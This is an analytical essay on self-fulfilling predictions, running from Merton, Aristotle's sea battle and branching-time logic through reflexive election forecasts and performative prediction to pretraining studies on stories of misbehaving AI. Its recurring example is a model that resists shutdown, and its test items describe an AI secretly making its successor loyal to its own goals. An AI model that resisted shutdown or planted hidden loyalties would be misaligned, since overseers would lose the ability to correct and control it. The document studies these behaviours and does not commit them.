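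Staff who expected the model to accept shutdown could easily have skipped the tests, missed the problem with the rewards and ended up with a model that also resisted. The prediction of resistance would then fail Biggs's test, even though acting on it had helped to produce the resistance. Whether the test sentence is arbitrary depends on how developers respond to it and to competing predictions. The cleanest way to find out would be to follow Rosenthal and Jacobson by giving several teams the same training plan, randomly assigning them different forecasts and comparing the results. This would be expensive for large models.

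The test sentence can therefore be arbitrary without being false. The staff may still be wrong, even before the model exists, to believe that it will turn out this way whatever they do.

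## The sea battle: whether a statement about an open future is true or false

The staff expected their next model to resist shutdown before that model existed, so there was not yet a model they could be wrong about. But the model will eventually either resist or not, which raises the question of whether their prediction was already true or false when they made it, even though nobody could tell which. Aristotle raised the same question about a sea battle in *De Interpretatione 9* in the fourth century BC, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

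### From truth to inevitability

In Anscombe's translation in *Aristotle and the Sea Battle* (1956), Aristotle begins the chapter by claiming that statements about what is or has come about must be true or false. He then considers two opposite predictions, that a sea battle will take place the next day and that it won't. If one of them is true today and the other false, as is natural to suppose, the outcome can seem impossible to change. For example, if it is already true that there will be a battle, it can seem that nobody can stop it.

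The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Future Contingents* sets out this worry as an argument, in a form close to one that the logician Richard of Lavenham discussed around 1380. Slightly shortened, it goes:

1. Either there will be a battle tomorrow or there will not.
2. If there will be, then it was already true yesterday that there would be a battle in two days.
3. Nobody can now change the past, so nobody can now change the fact that this was true yesterday.
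4. The battle follows from that fact, so nobody can now prevent the battle either.
5. The same reasoning applies if there will be no battle.
6. So whatever happens tomorrow, nobody can now prevent it.

The argument does not require anyone to have made a prediction. It also concerns a kind of necessity that changes with time. On Monday an admiral can still keep his ships in harbour the next day, but by Wednesday he can no longer change where they were on Tuesday. An outcome is *settled* when the facts so far fix it, and *open* when they don't. If the argument works, it shows that no outcome is ever open.

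Anyone who thinks some outcomes are open has to reject one of the steps. Most modern proposals reject either the first step or the assumption that no one has control over any truth about the past.

### Truth on a tree

In September 1958 Saul Kripke, then 17, wrote to the logician Arthur Prior and suggested picturing an undecided future as a tree. Suppose an oracle might announce on Monday night that there will be a sea battle on Tuesday. If she does, the admiral will take the fleet out, and it will either meet the enemy or miss them in fog. If she keeps silent, the fleet will stay in port and there will be no battle.

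```

┌── h1  battle
           ┌── m1  oracle speaks, ───────────┤
           │       fleet makes ready         └── h2  fog, no battle
m0 ────────┤
           │
           └── m2  oracle silent, ────────────── h3  no battle
                   fleet stays in port
```

The points m0, m1 and m2 are moments, and each complete path from left to right is a history. Paths divide towards the future and never rejoin, so every moment has only one past. The branches stand for what could really happen, rather than what people merely can't rule out.

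Truth is easy to define for a moment and a history taken together. "There will be a battle" is true at moment *m* on history *h* if there is a battle at some later moment on *h*. So at m1, when the oracle speaks, the sentence is true on h1 and false on h2.

Both histories contain m1 and the oracle's announcement, so she can't pick out one of them by saying that she means the actual future, the one that contains her announcement. MacFarlane makes this point about a similar case in *Future Contingents and Relative Truth*. A theory therefore needs a further rule for saying whether the sentence is true at m1, and not just whether it is true at m1 relative to a history.

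At m1, a fisherman who hasn't heard the oracle says the same sentence, and nobody hears him. On Tuesday the fog stays away and the fleets fight. The oracle's prediction helped cause the battle, but the fisherman's did not. To be useful for predictions, the false-belief condition should distinguish between the two.

### Five rules for "will"

William of Ockham, in the fourteenth century, thought that one of the possible futures is the one that will happen, and that God knows which. On this view, a prediction is true if it matches that future. If the fleets fight on Tuesday, the oracle's announcement was true on Monday, although fog could have made it false. Ockham escapes the argument by denying that every truth about the past is beyond change. Philosophers call "It was true on Sunday that there would be a battle on Tuesday" a soft fact, because it depends on what happens on Tuesday even though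 it looks like a fact about Sunday.

Nuel Belnap and Mitchell Green named the actual history the "thin red line", as if one path through the tree had been traced in red ink. MacFarlane objects that if there is such a line, the other branches aren't real possibilities. Given the past and the moment of speaking, only the red branch was ever going to continue, so the rest are possible only in the sense that people can't see the line. He thinks the idea appeals to us because of how we talk afterwards. When a coin has landed heads, we say that heads "was going to" come up. That makes sense after the toss, but if the coin had landed tails, we would say the same of tails. Someone looking at the whole tree from outside has no reason to favour either outcome.

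An Ockhamist can reply that "will happen" doesn't mean "must happen", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody has shown the view is inconsistent. The reply seems fair, but it leaves the red line rather mysterious, because nothing that exists on Monday makes one branch the actual one.

Prior preferred a stricter rule, which he called Peircean. A prediction is true at a moment only if it comes true on *every* history through that moment, and otherwise it is false. At m1, "There will be a battle" and "There will be no battle" are both false, because there may be a battle or there may be fog instead. Prior thought that nobody, not even God, can know what a free person will choose before they choose it, because there is nothing yet to know. He wrote of a free agent's action that "it wasn't going to be the case until that agent decided that it was".

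This rule leaves out the ordinary meaning of "will", which falls between "might" and "must". Someone who says it will be sunny in London tomorrow usually means more than that it may be, and less than that it has to be. The rule also implies that even if the ships fight on Tuesday, it was false on Monday that they would. Iacona and Iaquinto (2023), in *Postsemantic Peirceanism*, list three standard complaints against the view, though they think a different version can avoid them. One complaint is about probability. If every prediction of an open outcome is false, someone who knows the outcome is open should give the prediction no chance of being true. Yet the admiral could know that fog might prevent a battle and still sensibly think one 70% likely.

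In the 1920s and 1930s, the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave such predictions a third truth value, "undetermined". The oracle's sentence has this value at m1 and becomes true or false later. But in his logic the value of a compound sentence depends only on the values of its parts, and an "or" sentence with two undetermined parts is undetermined too. So "There will be a battle or there will not" is undetermined, although it is true on every branch.

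Prior showed that changing the table of values wouldn't help, and MacFarlane illustrates why. Suppose it is also undetermined whether there will be an eclipse. Then the parts of "There will be a battle or there will not be an eclipse" have the same values as the parts of "There will be a battle or there will not be a battle". Any such table must therefore give the two sentences the same value, but only the second is certain. This objection looks decisive to me against the table of values, but not against the view that the prediction itself is neither true nor false.

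Richmond Thomason kept that idea but not the table. In 1970 he proposed that a sentence is true at a moment if it is true on every history through that moment, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. Logicians call this method supervaluation. The oracle's prediction is neither true nor false at m1, but "There will be a battle or there will not" is true, because it is true on both h1 and h2. An "or" sentence can therefore be true when neither half is, which is a little odd.

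Thomason (2007), in *Truth After the Fact in Indeterminist Tense Logic*, raises a bigger problem for his own approach. Once a battle has happened, it is natural to think it had been true all along that it would happen. But if "true" means true on every branch, it was not true on Monday, when a foggy branch was still possible. His solution is to keep track of the later moment when someone asks the question. If someone asks on Tuesday whether the prediction was true on Monday, only the histories that include Tuesday's battle count.

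MacFarlane makes a similar idea the centre of his theory. In his example, Jake says on Monday that there will be a sea battle the next day, and on Tuesday, during the battle, Sally tells him that he was right. MacFarlane thinks that Sally's remark is correct, but that it would also have been correct on Monday to call Jake's statement neither true nor false. He reconciles the two by making a statement's truth depend on when it is assessed. A prediction made at moment *u* and assessed from moment *a* is true if it is true at *u* on every history that passes through both *u* and *a*. Jake's prediction is therefore neither true nor false when assessed on Monday, true when assessed from the middle of the battle, and false when assessed from a peaceful Tuesday.

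Gareth Evans made the best-known objection, though he was objecting to a different theory. He argued that an assertion, like any other act, is right or wrong once and for all. If its correctness varied with the time of assessment, a speaker wouldn't know what to aim at. MacFarlane answers with the example of rock-paper-scissors played by several people. A player who throws rock can beat one opponent and lose to another, so nobody can aim simply to win, but the game still makes sense. He suggests that asserting something commits the speaker to defending it when challenged and withdrawing it if the defence fails.

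This is awkward for forecasters. If somebody proves to Jake on Monday that the battle is still open, he has to take his prediction back, even though on Tuesday he could have defended it by pointing at the ships. But most forecasters would admit that the outcome is open and still stand by the forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) calls the general difficulty the assertion problem: if no prediction of an open outcome is true when someone makes it, why is anyone entitled to make one? Prior's and Thomason's views also face this problem, but Ockham's does not.

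### The oracle and the fisherman

The table below contains inferences from these philosophers' rules, since none of them was writing about Merton. It assumes that the outcome was open at m1 and that the battle then took place.

| View | The prediction on Monday | The same prediction, looking back on Tuesday | Who meets Merton's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One branch is the actual future (Ockham) | True, though nobody can tell | It was true | Neither speaker |
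| "Will" means "on every branch" (Prior) | False | It was false | Both speakers |
| Third truth value (Łukasiewicz) | Undetermined | It was undetermined | Neither speaker |
| True or false only if all branches agree (Thomason) | Neither | Neither, or true on his 2007 revision | Neither speaker |
| Truth depends on the time of assessment (MacFarlane) | Neither | It was true | Neither speaker |

The condition doesn't pick out the oracle alone on any of the five theories, because the oracle and the fisherman uttered the same sentence at the same moment, with the same futures ahead of them. On these theories, whether a sentence is true depends on what someone says, when they say it, where the histories lead and, for MacFarlane, when somebody assesses it, but not on whether the sentence had any influence. A sixth theory would do no better unless it built causes into the definition of truth, and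 then it would no longer explain the prophecy's influence by its falsity.

Merton also described a false conception that *becomes* true. Testing whether a prediction can do this requires a fixed date, as in "There will be a battle on Tuesday". For Ockham, the truth value of this prediction never changes. For Thomason, it can go from neither true nor false to true, but not from false to true. The logician Restall explains that truth under supervaluation persists because the histories through a later moment are only some of those through an earlier one, so whatever is true on all the earlier histories is still true on those that remain. Falsehood persists for the same reason. A prediction that is false by Thomason's rule fails on every history, so nothing anyone does afterwards can make it true. The same applies to a prediction that a bank will fail, made when its loans are so good that nobody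 has reason to withdraw their money.

Only Prior's rule lets a dated prediction start out false and end up true. Merton would need something like it to apply his definition literally to predictions, and he would then have to accept the fisherman's case as well as the oracle's. Every successful forecast of an open outcome would count as initially false, including a lucky guess about a coin toss.

The stronger belief that the battle is bound to happen is false at m1 on all five views, so someone defending Merton could appeal to that belief instead. But the fisherman could have held it too. He would have been just as mistaken as the oracle, and his mistake would still have had no effect.

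### Just before and just after publication

Perhaps the important thing about a self-fulfilling prophecy is the change it causes. This suggests a test, original to this report, which compares whether the outcome is open or settled just before and just after someone publishes the prediction. If the outcome was open before and settled after, publication settled it, but if it was already settled, the prediction was true all along.

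An advantage of the test is that nobody has to decide first whether predictions about open outcomes are true, false or neither. "Settled" means that the outcome happens on every branch from that moment on, and supporters of all five views can accept that definition.

Suppose there is no chance of fog, which removes h2 from the tree. At m0 the battle is open, since the oracle may keep silent. At m1 she has spoken, the fleet will sail, and every remaining branch contains a battle. The test gives the right answer for the oracle. But it wrongly gives the same answer for the fisherman, who muttered his prediction at the same moment, because the battle was open before he spoke and settled afterwards.

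The obvious repair is to change one thing at a time. There is still a battle if only the oracle speaks, but not if only the fisherman does. This repair replaces the before-and-after comparison with the counterfactual baseline, which compares what happened with what would have happened without the prediction.

If the fog is put back, the battle is open at m0 and still open at m1, so by the test the announcement settled nothing, even though there could have been no battle without it. Most real cases are probably more like this. Depositors who hear a rumour about their bank still have to decide whether to queue, as developers do about how to respond to a forecast about their model.

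The test can also be applied at the wrong moment. Suppose that on Sunday the priests gave the oracle orders she could not disobey, and that the admiral always obeys her. The battle was then already settled just before her announcement on Monday, so the test wrongly groups her with people who merely foresee events, even though the battle was settled in advance only because her announcement was.

The before-and-after test therefore works only if the outcome is still open when the prediction appears, nothing else relevant happens at the same time, and people's reactions are certain. Otherwise, one needs to know what would have happened without the prediction. On the tree above this is easy, because the branch where the oracle keeps silent leads only to peace. But if the enemy might or might not have attacked the harbour had the oracle kept silent, would there have been a battle anyway?

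The tree alone doesn't settle the question, since one branch after m2 would have a battle and another would not. Belnap and Green argued that believers in a thin red line need one through every moment that might have been reached, as well as through the moments that are reached. The sixteenth-century Jesuit Luis Molina had held a similar view. He thought that God knows what each person would freely do in any circumstances, including those that never arise. If there are such facts, then there is a fact about whether a battle would have followed the oracle's silence, though no human could discover it. Otherwise, one can say only that there might have been a battle. The same doubt came up about whether the crowd would have dispersed if the police had held back.

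### If nothing was ever open

So far, this section has treated the outcome of the battle as open when the oracle speaks. Determinism, the view that the past and the laws of nature together allow only one future, would rule this out. A tree for a deterministic world has a single history and no forks. MacFarlane writes, "Determinism may be true, but it is not for the semanticist to say so." The question belongs to physics and perhaps metaphysics.

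If determinism is true, the disagreement between the five views disappears. There is only one possible history, so a prediction that comes true on the actual history comes true on every history. No prediction is undetermined, and the time of assessment makes no difference. So a prediction that comes true was true when someone made it, even by Prior's rule, and Merton's condition applies to no fulfilled prediction. The before-and-after test becomes useless, because its result is always that the outcome was settled beforehand.

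It doesn't follow that the battle would have happened whatever anyone did. The single line includes the oracle's announcement and the admiral's decision to sail. If the fleets would not have met in a slightly different world where she said nothing, then her prophecy caused the battle, even though it had been true for centuries.

A prophecy can make itself true and also have been true all along. In a deterministic world this holds for every self-fulfilling prophecy, so it is more useful to contrast such a prophecy with one that would have come true even if nobody had acted on it.

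People in a deterministic world would still draw trees of possible futures, because they wouldn't know which future was coming. The branches would show gaps in their knowledge. If an admiral thought a battle was 70% likely, the 70% would measure the strength of his evidence about an outcome that was already settled. His uncertainty would probably feel the same to him if the future were open.

### The next model on each view

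Suppose someone says in March, "The next model will resist shutdown", meaning the particular model that the company will train next. On some branches of the future, the company trains it with rewards that produce resistance. On others it uses different rewards, and on a few it never trains another model. "The next model" therefore refers to different systems on different branches, and on a few it refers to nothing. In October the company has a new model, and that model resists shutdown.

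If one of these branches was the actual future, the sentence was true in March. By Prior's rule, it was false in March, and it would also have been false if the model had turned out docile. According to Łukasiewicz, and by Thomason's original rule, it was neither true nor false.

On MacFarlane's view, the prediction that the model would resist was neither true nor false in March, but in October its author can correctly say, "What I said was true." Merton's prophet may therefore cite the events as proof that the prediction was true, but not as proof that the model was always going to resist.

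All of this assumes that it was still open in March whether the model would resist. If the plan, the data and everything else that would affect the model had already settled that it would, the sentence was true in March on every view. How much is settled before training starts is an empirical question, which can't be answered from the logic of "will".

A second forecaster might have written the same sentence in March in a notebook that nobody else ever opened. On each view, the notebook sentence has the same truth value as the published one, though only the published one could have reached the training data or the developers.

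## The published election forecast: changed odds and more than one accurate prediction

The published sentence and the one in the notebook have the same truth value, so they must differ in their effects. *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions* (Kopec, 2011) treats such effects as changes in probability. Its main example is an invented US presidential election.

In an election between Smith and Jones, Smith leads by nine votes among people who will vote and have already chosen a candidate. Another ten voters are undecided and will each toss a coin, voting for Smith on heads and Jones on tails. A respected analyst concludes from unpublished polls that Jones will win. If she announces this on television, 18 people who had planned to stay at home will vote for Jones, and nobody else will change their plans.

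If she says nothing, Jones wins only if all ten tosses come up tails, which would give Jones ten more votes and a majority of one. The chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so Smith wins with a probability of 1,023/1,024, just over 99.9%. If she makes the announcement, the 18 extra voters turn Smith's lead of nine into a deficit of nine. Smith then needs all ten tosses to come up heads, so Jones wins with a probability of just over 99.9%.

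### From wheat farmers to coin tossers

Philosophers call a prediction *reflexive* if it pushes the outcome it is about either towards the prediction or away from it. In 1963, Roger Buck gave the example of an economist who forecasts a glut of wheat and a fall in its price. Farmers believe him and use their land for other things, so the glut never comes.

Harel sets out Buck's four conditions for a reflexive prediction. First, the prediction's truth value would have been different if it had been private instead of public, or the reverse. Second, its being public or private was necessary for people to hold the relevant beliefs. Third, people believed the prediction and acted on it, or would have if they had heard it. Fourth, something about its publication or the consequences was abnormal, or at least unexpected.

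In 1973 George Romanos proposed a simpler definition that doesn't mention belief. He required only that the way someone words and spreads a prediction help cause it to come out true or false. Kopec keeps most of this definition but treats a prediction as an abstract claim that people can express in many ways. A school that puts a new pupil in the reading group for poor performers has expressed the claim that she will perform poorly, at least to anyone who knows what the group is for.

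Kopec also found a gap in Romanos's account, which counts a prediction as self-fulfilling if spreading it is sufficient, in the circumstances, to bring about the event. Kopec doesn't think a prediction fulfills itself if the event would have happened anyway. He therefore calls a prediction *strongly reflexive* if publishing it is sufficient to make it true when it would otherwise have been false, or the reverse.

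Even the election prediction isn't strongly reflexive, because announcing it isn't certain to change the winner. Suppose each coin would land the same way whether or not the analyst speaks. Her announcement then changes the winner if there are between one and nine heads, which has a probability of 1,022/1,024, or about 99.8%. In those cases the prophecy is what King and Mertens call transformative. With ten tails, Jones would have won anyway, and with ten heads, Smith wins despite the announcement.

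Kopec's solution is to define a wider class of predictions. A prediction is *weakly reflexive* if publishing it changes the probability of the predicted event. It is weakly self-fulfilling if the probability goes up and weakly self-frustrating if it goes down. The word "weakly" is slightly misleading because the class also includes large effects, such as an announcement that raises Jones's chances from 0.1% to 99.9%.

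Harel thinks definitions in this tradition are too broad. He imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors report the prediction because the subject is fashionable, without believing or disbelieving it, and their reports bring the total up to the predicted number. Kopec would have to count this prediction as self-fulfilling, but Harel wouldn't, because nobody acted on a belief in it. A broad definition does suit predictions that reach a model through its training text, however.

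Harel also distrusts comparisons with what would have happened otherwise, since nobody can observe it. He prefers to compare the predictions a theory gave before people believed it with those it gave afterwards. If an analyst's forecasts failed for years while they were private and began to succeed once she was on television, that would be suspicious, but her methods or the voters might also have changed. To rule this out, we need some idea of how her forecasts would have done if she had stayed off television, which is the comparison Harel hoped to avoid.

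### Improbable instead of false

Merton's condition requires "Jones will win" to be false before anyone has tossed a coin, which raises all the difficulties about undecided futures. The claim "Jones would probably lose if nobody broadcast this" raises fewer of them, because it can be true while the outcome is still open and doesn't require a fact about how each coin would have landed. It also distinguishes the broadcast from a private note, which leaves the odds unchanged.

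Kopec's definition doesn't require the event to be improbable beforehand. A broadcast that raised Jones's chances from 60% to 65% would also be weakly self-fulfilling, even though he was already the favourite. To keep Merton's contrast with predictions that were right from the start, we therefore need the starting figure to judge how good the prediction would have been without the broadcast, as well as the change to judge how much the broadcast mattered.

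It is less clear what people should conclude once the prediction has come true. Kopec explores this with an even smaller election, in which A, B and C each toss a fair coin to choose between candidates X and Y. An analyst hypothesizes that A will vote for X and therefore predicts that X will win. The last column below gives the chance of X winning if her hypothesis is true, divided by the chance if it is false. A win for X supports the hypothesis if this ratio is above 1 and counts against it if the ratio is below 1.

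| How the voters react | X's chance if A votes for X | X's chance if A votes for Y | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| They hear no prediction | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3 |
| B votes for X, while A and C still toss | 1 | 1/2 | 2 |
| A tosses first; if she gets Y, B and C vote for X, otherwise they toss | 3/4 | 1 | 3/4 |
| A tosses first; if she gets X, B and C vote for X, otherwise they toss | 1 | 1/4 | 4 |

The announcement makes X more likely to win in each of the last three rows. Yet a win for X is weaker evidence for the analyst's hypothesis in the second row, evidence against it in the third, and stronger evidence for it in the fourth. If the prediction is strongly self-fulfilling, the ratio is exactly 1 and its success is no evidence either way. To judge what a win shows about the hypothesis, one therefore has to know how people reacted to the announcement, as well as that it made X more likely to win.

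### Can a published forecast be accurate?

Kopec left forecasts that state a probability, such as "Jones has a 90% chance", for later work. A more basic question is whether such forecasts can still be right after people have reacted to them. Economists had asked this long before. In 1928 Oskar Morgenstern argued that they couldn't, because an economic forecast with enough authority would change what people did and so make itself wrong. If the forecaster corrected it for people's reaction, they would react to the correction, and so on without end.

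Herbert Simon answered him in a 1954 paper on elections, as did Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) in *The Predictability of Social Events*, on prices. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) gives a simple version of the argument. Let R(*p*) be the probability of the event after someone publishes the forecast *p*. The forecast is accurate if R(*p*) = *p*, which makes *p* a fixed point of R. On a graph of R(*p*) against *p*, these fixed points are where the curve meets the diagonal. Because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, the curve starts at or above the diagonal when *p* = 0 and ends at or below it when *p* = 1. If R is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, the curve must meet the diagonal somewhere, so at least one published forecast is accurate.

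In an invented case, publishing a forecast of *p* makes the event's probability 0.2 + 0.5*p*. A forecast of 0.7 is then too high, because publishing it makes the probability 0.55, and a forecast of 0.1 is too low, because the probability becomes 0.25. The only accurate forecast is 0.4, the solution of *p* = 0.2 + 0.5*p*.

The formula doesn't show whether the probability was already 0.4 before anyone published a forecast. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) has a model in which publishing a forecast moves the probability part of the way from its original value towards the forecast. If the original value is 0.4 and the probability moves halfway, the result is exactly 0.2 + 0.5*p*. Publishing 0.4 then changes nothing, because it was already the correct probability. But perhaps voters treat silence as they would a forecast of zero, so that the original value is 0.2. Publishing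 0.4 then doubles the chance of the event and is still accurate. The published forecast and the results would look the same in both cases.

The 1954 argument shows that an accurate forecast exists, but not how to find it. Buck took it to mean that a forecaster who keeps correcting for people's reactions will eventually reach an accurate forecast. Grunberg and Modigliani objected in *Reflexive Prediction* (1965) that this misunderstood their theorem. If voters like underdogs and a forecast of *p* produces a probability of 1 − *p*, a forecast of 0.5 is accurate, but a forecaster who starts at 0.4 corrects to 0.6, then back to 0.4, and never gets any closer.

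To find an accurate forecast, the forecaster would have to know how people will react to it, including how much they will believe her. Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* that this is a lot to know, and that forecasters may never find an accurate forecast even when one exists.

Others doubt that the response is continuous, and Harel collects several of their arguments. In a town with ten voters, a candidate's share can be 40% or 50% but not 45%. Voters also hear rounded figures, and shoppers react differently to $39.99 and $40. The first point matters less for a forecast of who will win, because the probability of winning can vary smoothly even if the number of votes can't. The others are harder to dismiss. People may well react to which candidate is the favourite, and that changes abruptly at 50%.

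### Two forecasts that would both be right

Suppose that any forecast below 0.5 leads to a 0.1 probability of winning, because supporters of an apparent loser stay at home, and that any other forecast leads to a probability of 0.9. Because the response now jumps at 0.5, the 1954 argument no longer guarantees an accurate forecast, but forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 are both accurate. More than one forecast can also be accurate without a jump, since a steep but continuous curve between the same two levels would keep both and add a third between them.

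If many elections worked like this, a forecaster who always published 0.9 would see her candidates win about nine times in ten, and a rival who always published 0.1 for similar candidates would see them win about one time in ten. Both would have excellent records, much as Diamond's depositors would be right whether they expected a run or not. No one could tell from either record that the other forecast would have done equally well.

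Applying Merton's condition here requires knowing the probability if nobody publishes a forecast. Suppose it is 0.5. Merton could then call both 0.1 and 0.9 false at first. But that suggests the forecasters should have published the true figure instead, and they couldn't have, because publishing 0.5 raises the probability to 0.9 and leaves the forecast off by 0.4.

In Merton's examples, a true belief could replace the false one. Depositors at the Last National would have done well to learn that their bank was solvent. In this election there is no such correction to make, and the forecaster, like the police commander, has to ask which outcome she wants. Sometimes she could also say nothing. But if several newspapers will publish forecasts whatever she does, the figure of 0.5 does not apply, because it describes an election with no published forecast.

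Palacio-Vera calls people who do whatever they expect others to do "trackers". He finds that in a group made up entirely of trackers, a correct public prediction can be possible even when a correct private one is not, provided that everyone believes the public prediction. The announcement gives the trackers something to coordinate on, which they lacked before.

If the example is reversed, so that publishing a forecast below 0.5 makes the event's probability 0.9 and publishing any other forecast makes it 0.1, no single forecast is accurate. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) shows that a forecaster can still be accurate on average by choosing her forecast at random. For example, she could toss a coin to decide whether to publish 0.499 or 0.5. The event would then happen about half the time, which matches her forecasts of about 50%, but each forecast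 would still be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

### Models that learn from their own effects

The same problem arose in machine learning when companies began using models to make decisions about the people whose behaviour the models predicted. If a lender's model predicts that an applicant will fail to repay, for example, the lender may charge her more interest, which makes it harder for her to repay. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt introduced a general framework for such cases, which they called *performative prediction*. In their framework, the data depend on which model is in use, rather than coming from a fixed source as in ordinary theory.

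This leads to two standards for a good model. A model is *performatively stable* if no alternative would better fit the data that the model helped to produce. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the smallest error when each model is judged on the data its own use would produce. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the resulting data never give a reason to change the model.

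Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining. In the first invented election, this means publishing a forecast, observing how often the event happens, and publishing that figure next time. Starting from 0.7, the forecasts are 0.55, 0.475, 0.4375 and so on, halving the distance to 0.4 at each step. Perdomo and his co-authors proved that retraining converges on a single stable model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error meets certain mathematical conditions. The second election doesn't meet their requirement for a weak response, because of the jump. Retraining from 0.6 leads to 0.9 and retraining from 0.3 leads to 0.1, so the accurate forecast the developers reach depends on their starting guess.

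*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that with stronger feedback, a single stable model may not exist or may be too hard to compute in practice. The paper's main result is that a large family of standard learning algorithms, which keep adjusting as data arrive, can still reach performative stability.

Stability is a weak standard, however. Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that a forecaster who influences outcomes can pass any reasonable statistical check of whether her forecasts match those outcomes. To someone looking at the data, she seems to predict outcomes very well without influencing them. He also constructs a case in which a predictor passes all these checks but explains none of the variation in outcomes, although other predictors would have had much smaller errors.

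Distinguishing a prediction's influence from its foresight therefore takes a particular kind of data. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, by Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, studies when the two can be separated. If a lender always makes the same prediction about applicants with the same finances, its records can't show whether those finances or the prediction led them to default. Some randomness in the predictions would help, and so can cut-offs, since two applicants with almost identical finances may fall on either side of one and get different predictions. In each case, the records must include both the predictions and the outcomes.

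### Rewards for being wrong

Paying forecasters for accuracy might produce accurate forecasts. A *proper scoring rule* rewards forecasters so that they do best by stating the probability they believe, as long as they can't influence the event. For example, the Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better.

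Caspar Oesterheld and his co-authors showed in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that this no longer holds when forecasts affect the outcomes they predict. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there are cases where only one fixed point exists and the forecaster scores better by publishing a different forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the world responds to forecasts, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point.

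The first invented election already has this problem. If the forecaster publishes the accurate figure of 0.4, her average penalty is 0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24. If she publishes 0, the probability falls to 0.2, and her average penalty is 0.2 × 1² + 0.8 × 0² = 0.20. Her forecast of 0 is wrong by 20 percentage points, but it makes the result easier to predict, which lowers her average penalty by more than the error raises it. In the terminology of performative prediction, 0.4 is stable and 0 is optimal.

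In the second election, small changes to a forecast near 0.1 or 0.9 don't affect the odds, so she gains nothing by moving it away from the accurate value. Each accurate forecast has an average penalty of 0.09. A private forecast of 0.5 that influenced nobody would have had an average penalty of 0.25. The score therefore rewards her for influencing the election, and the reward is the same whichever candidate she helps.

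### The test sentence

"The next model will resist shutdown" states no probability, so nobody can say whether publishing it made resistance more likely or less likely than the speaker claimed. Adding "with a probability of 60%" helps, provided the speaker says whether this allows for the effects of publication. The prediction also needs a counterfactual baseline, such as a world in which this forecaster kept quiet, or one in which nobody had ever written about machines that refuse to be switched off. The second world would differ from ours far more.

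Suppose the probability of resistance is 60% if the forecast is published and 5% if it isn't, and that publication never prevents resistance that would have happened anyway. If the forecast is published and the model resists, the chance that it would not have resisted without the forecast is 55/60, or about 92%. If the probability without publication were 55% instead, that chance would be only 5/60, or about 8%. The assumption that publication never prevents resistance is strong, because the same forecast could encourage resistance through the training data and discourage it through the developers. Observing a single model can't confirm these probabilities. That would take something like the experiment with randomly assigned forecasts.

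## Language models trained on descriptions of misbehaving AI

Several research groups have trained versions of a model on text that differs in what it contains about AI, then compared how the versions behave. This is similar to assigning forecasts at random to teams of developers, which nobody has yet done. Because researchers can also train and test a version without the prediction, they don't have to estimate what would have happened without it, as they must with an election or a crowd.

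### How a sentence becomes a behaviour

Statements about machines in a model's pretraining text could change how the model acts, even though pretraining only teaches it to predict text. Suppose thousands of web pages describe a chatbot called Heron that answers every question in rhyme, but none of them quotes its answers. Someone later gives a model trained on those pages a prompt that begins "You are Heron" and asks about trains to Leeds. Given those pages, the most likely continuation is a rhyme about trains to Leeds. If the model produces one, it has applied a fact from its training text that is not in the prompt.

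Researchers call this *out-of-context learning*, where the "context" is the text in front of the model when it answers. Tice and colleagues describe it as absorbing statements during training and applying them in different settings. The same process could apply if the training text described "an AI assistant" avoiding shutdown instead of Heron rhyming. Developers routinely tell their models that they are AI assistants, so a model trained on many stories about AI systems that resist shutdown may do the same. The stories would only have to change the probability of this behavior for any prediction among them to be weakly reflexive in Kopec's sense.

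### Four versions of a small model

Tice and colleagues pretrained models with 6.9 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, on 500 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of web text. They then trained the models on 50 billion tokens of mostly higher-quality text, a stage called midtraining. The models are small, and each cost about $35,000 to train.

The first version had ordinary text. For the second, the researchers used a list of keywords to remove most documents about AI, roughly 9% of the pretraining text, and replaced them with other documents. The third had ordinary text plus stories in which AI systems misbehave, and the fourth had ordinary text plus stories in which they behave well. The added stories made up about 1% of the total. Other language models wrote them as news reports, research papers, film plots and science fiction.

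The test had 4,174 questions, each describing a situation and offering two actions, one of them misaligned. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the AI's own. For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers had generated stories about similar situations, roughly 2,800 of each kind per question. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. They asked the models every question in several formats and with the answers in both orders.

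| Text about AI in training | Misaligned choices, questions with matching stories | Misaligned choices, questions without |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary, plus misalignment stories | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary, plus alignment stories | 9% | 6% |

The stories about good behaviour had by far the larger effect, which extended to questions that no story matched. The stories about bad behaviour had a modest effect on the questions they matched and none on the others.

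The type of text also mattered. In a separate trial, classic novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, worked much less well than short documents about the same dilemmas as the test. So a forecast that describes a specific situation might have more influence than a novel with a sinister robot, although the trial only covered good behaviour.

### Was the prediction false?

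On the questions with matching stories, the ordinary model chose misaligned actions 45% of the time, and the model trained on misalignment stories chose them 51% of the time. The prediction "The model will choose misaligned actions at least half the time" is therefore false of the first model and true of the second, though the threshold of a half is only for illustration. If the stories count as expressing that prediction, this looks like the case Merton described.

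This result depends heavily on the threshold, though. The sentence would be true of both models with a threshold of 40% and false of both with 55%. A model that chose at random would score 50%, and so would one that always picked the first answer, because the researchers reversed the order of the answers. The 51% could therefore reflect some confusion as well as a leaning towards misbehaviour.

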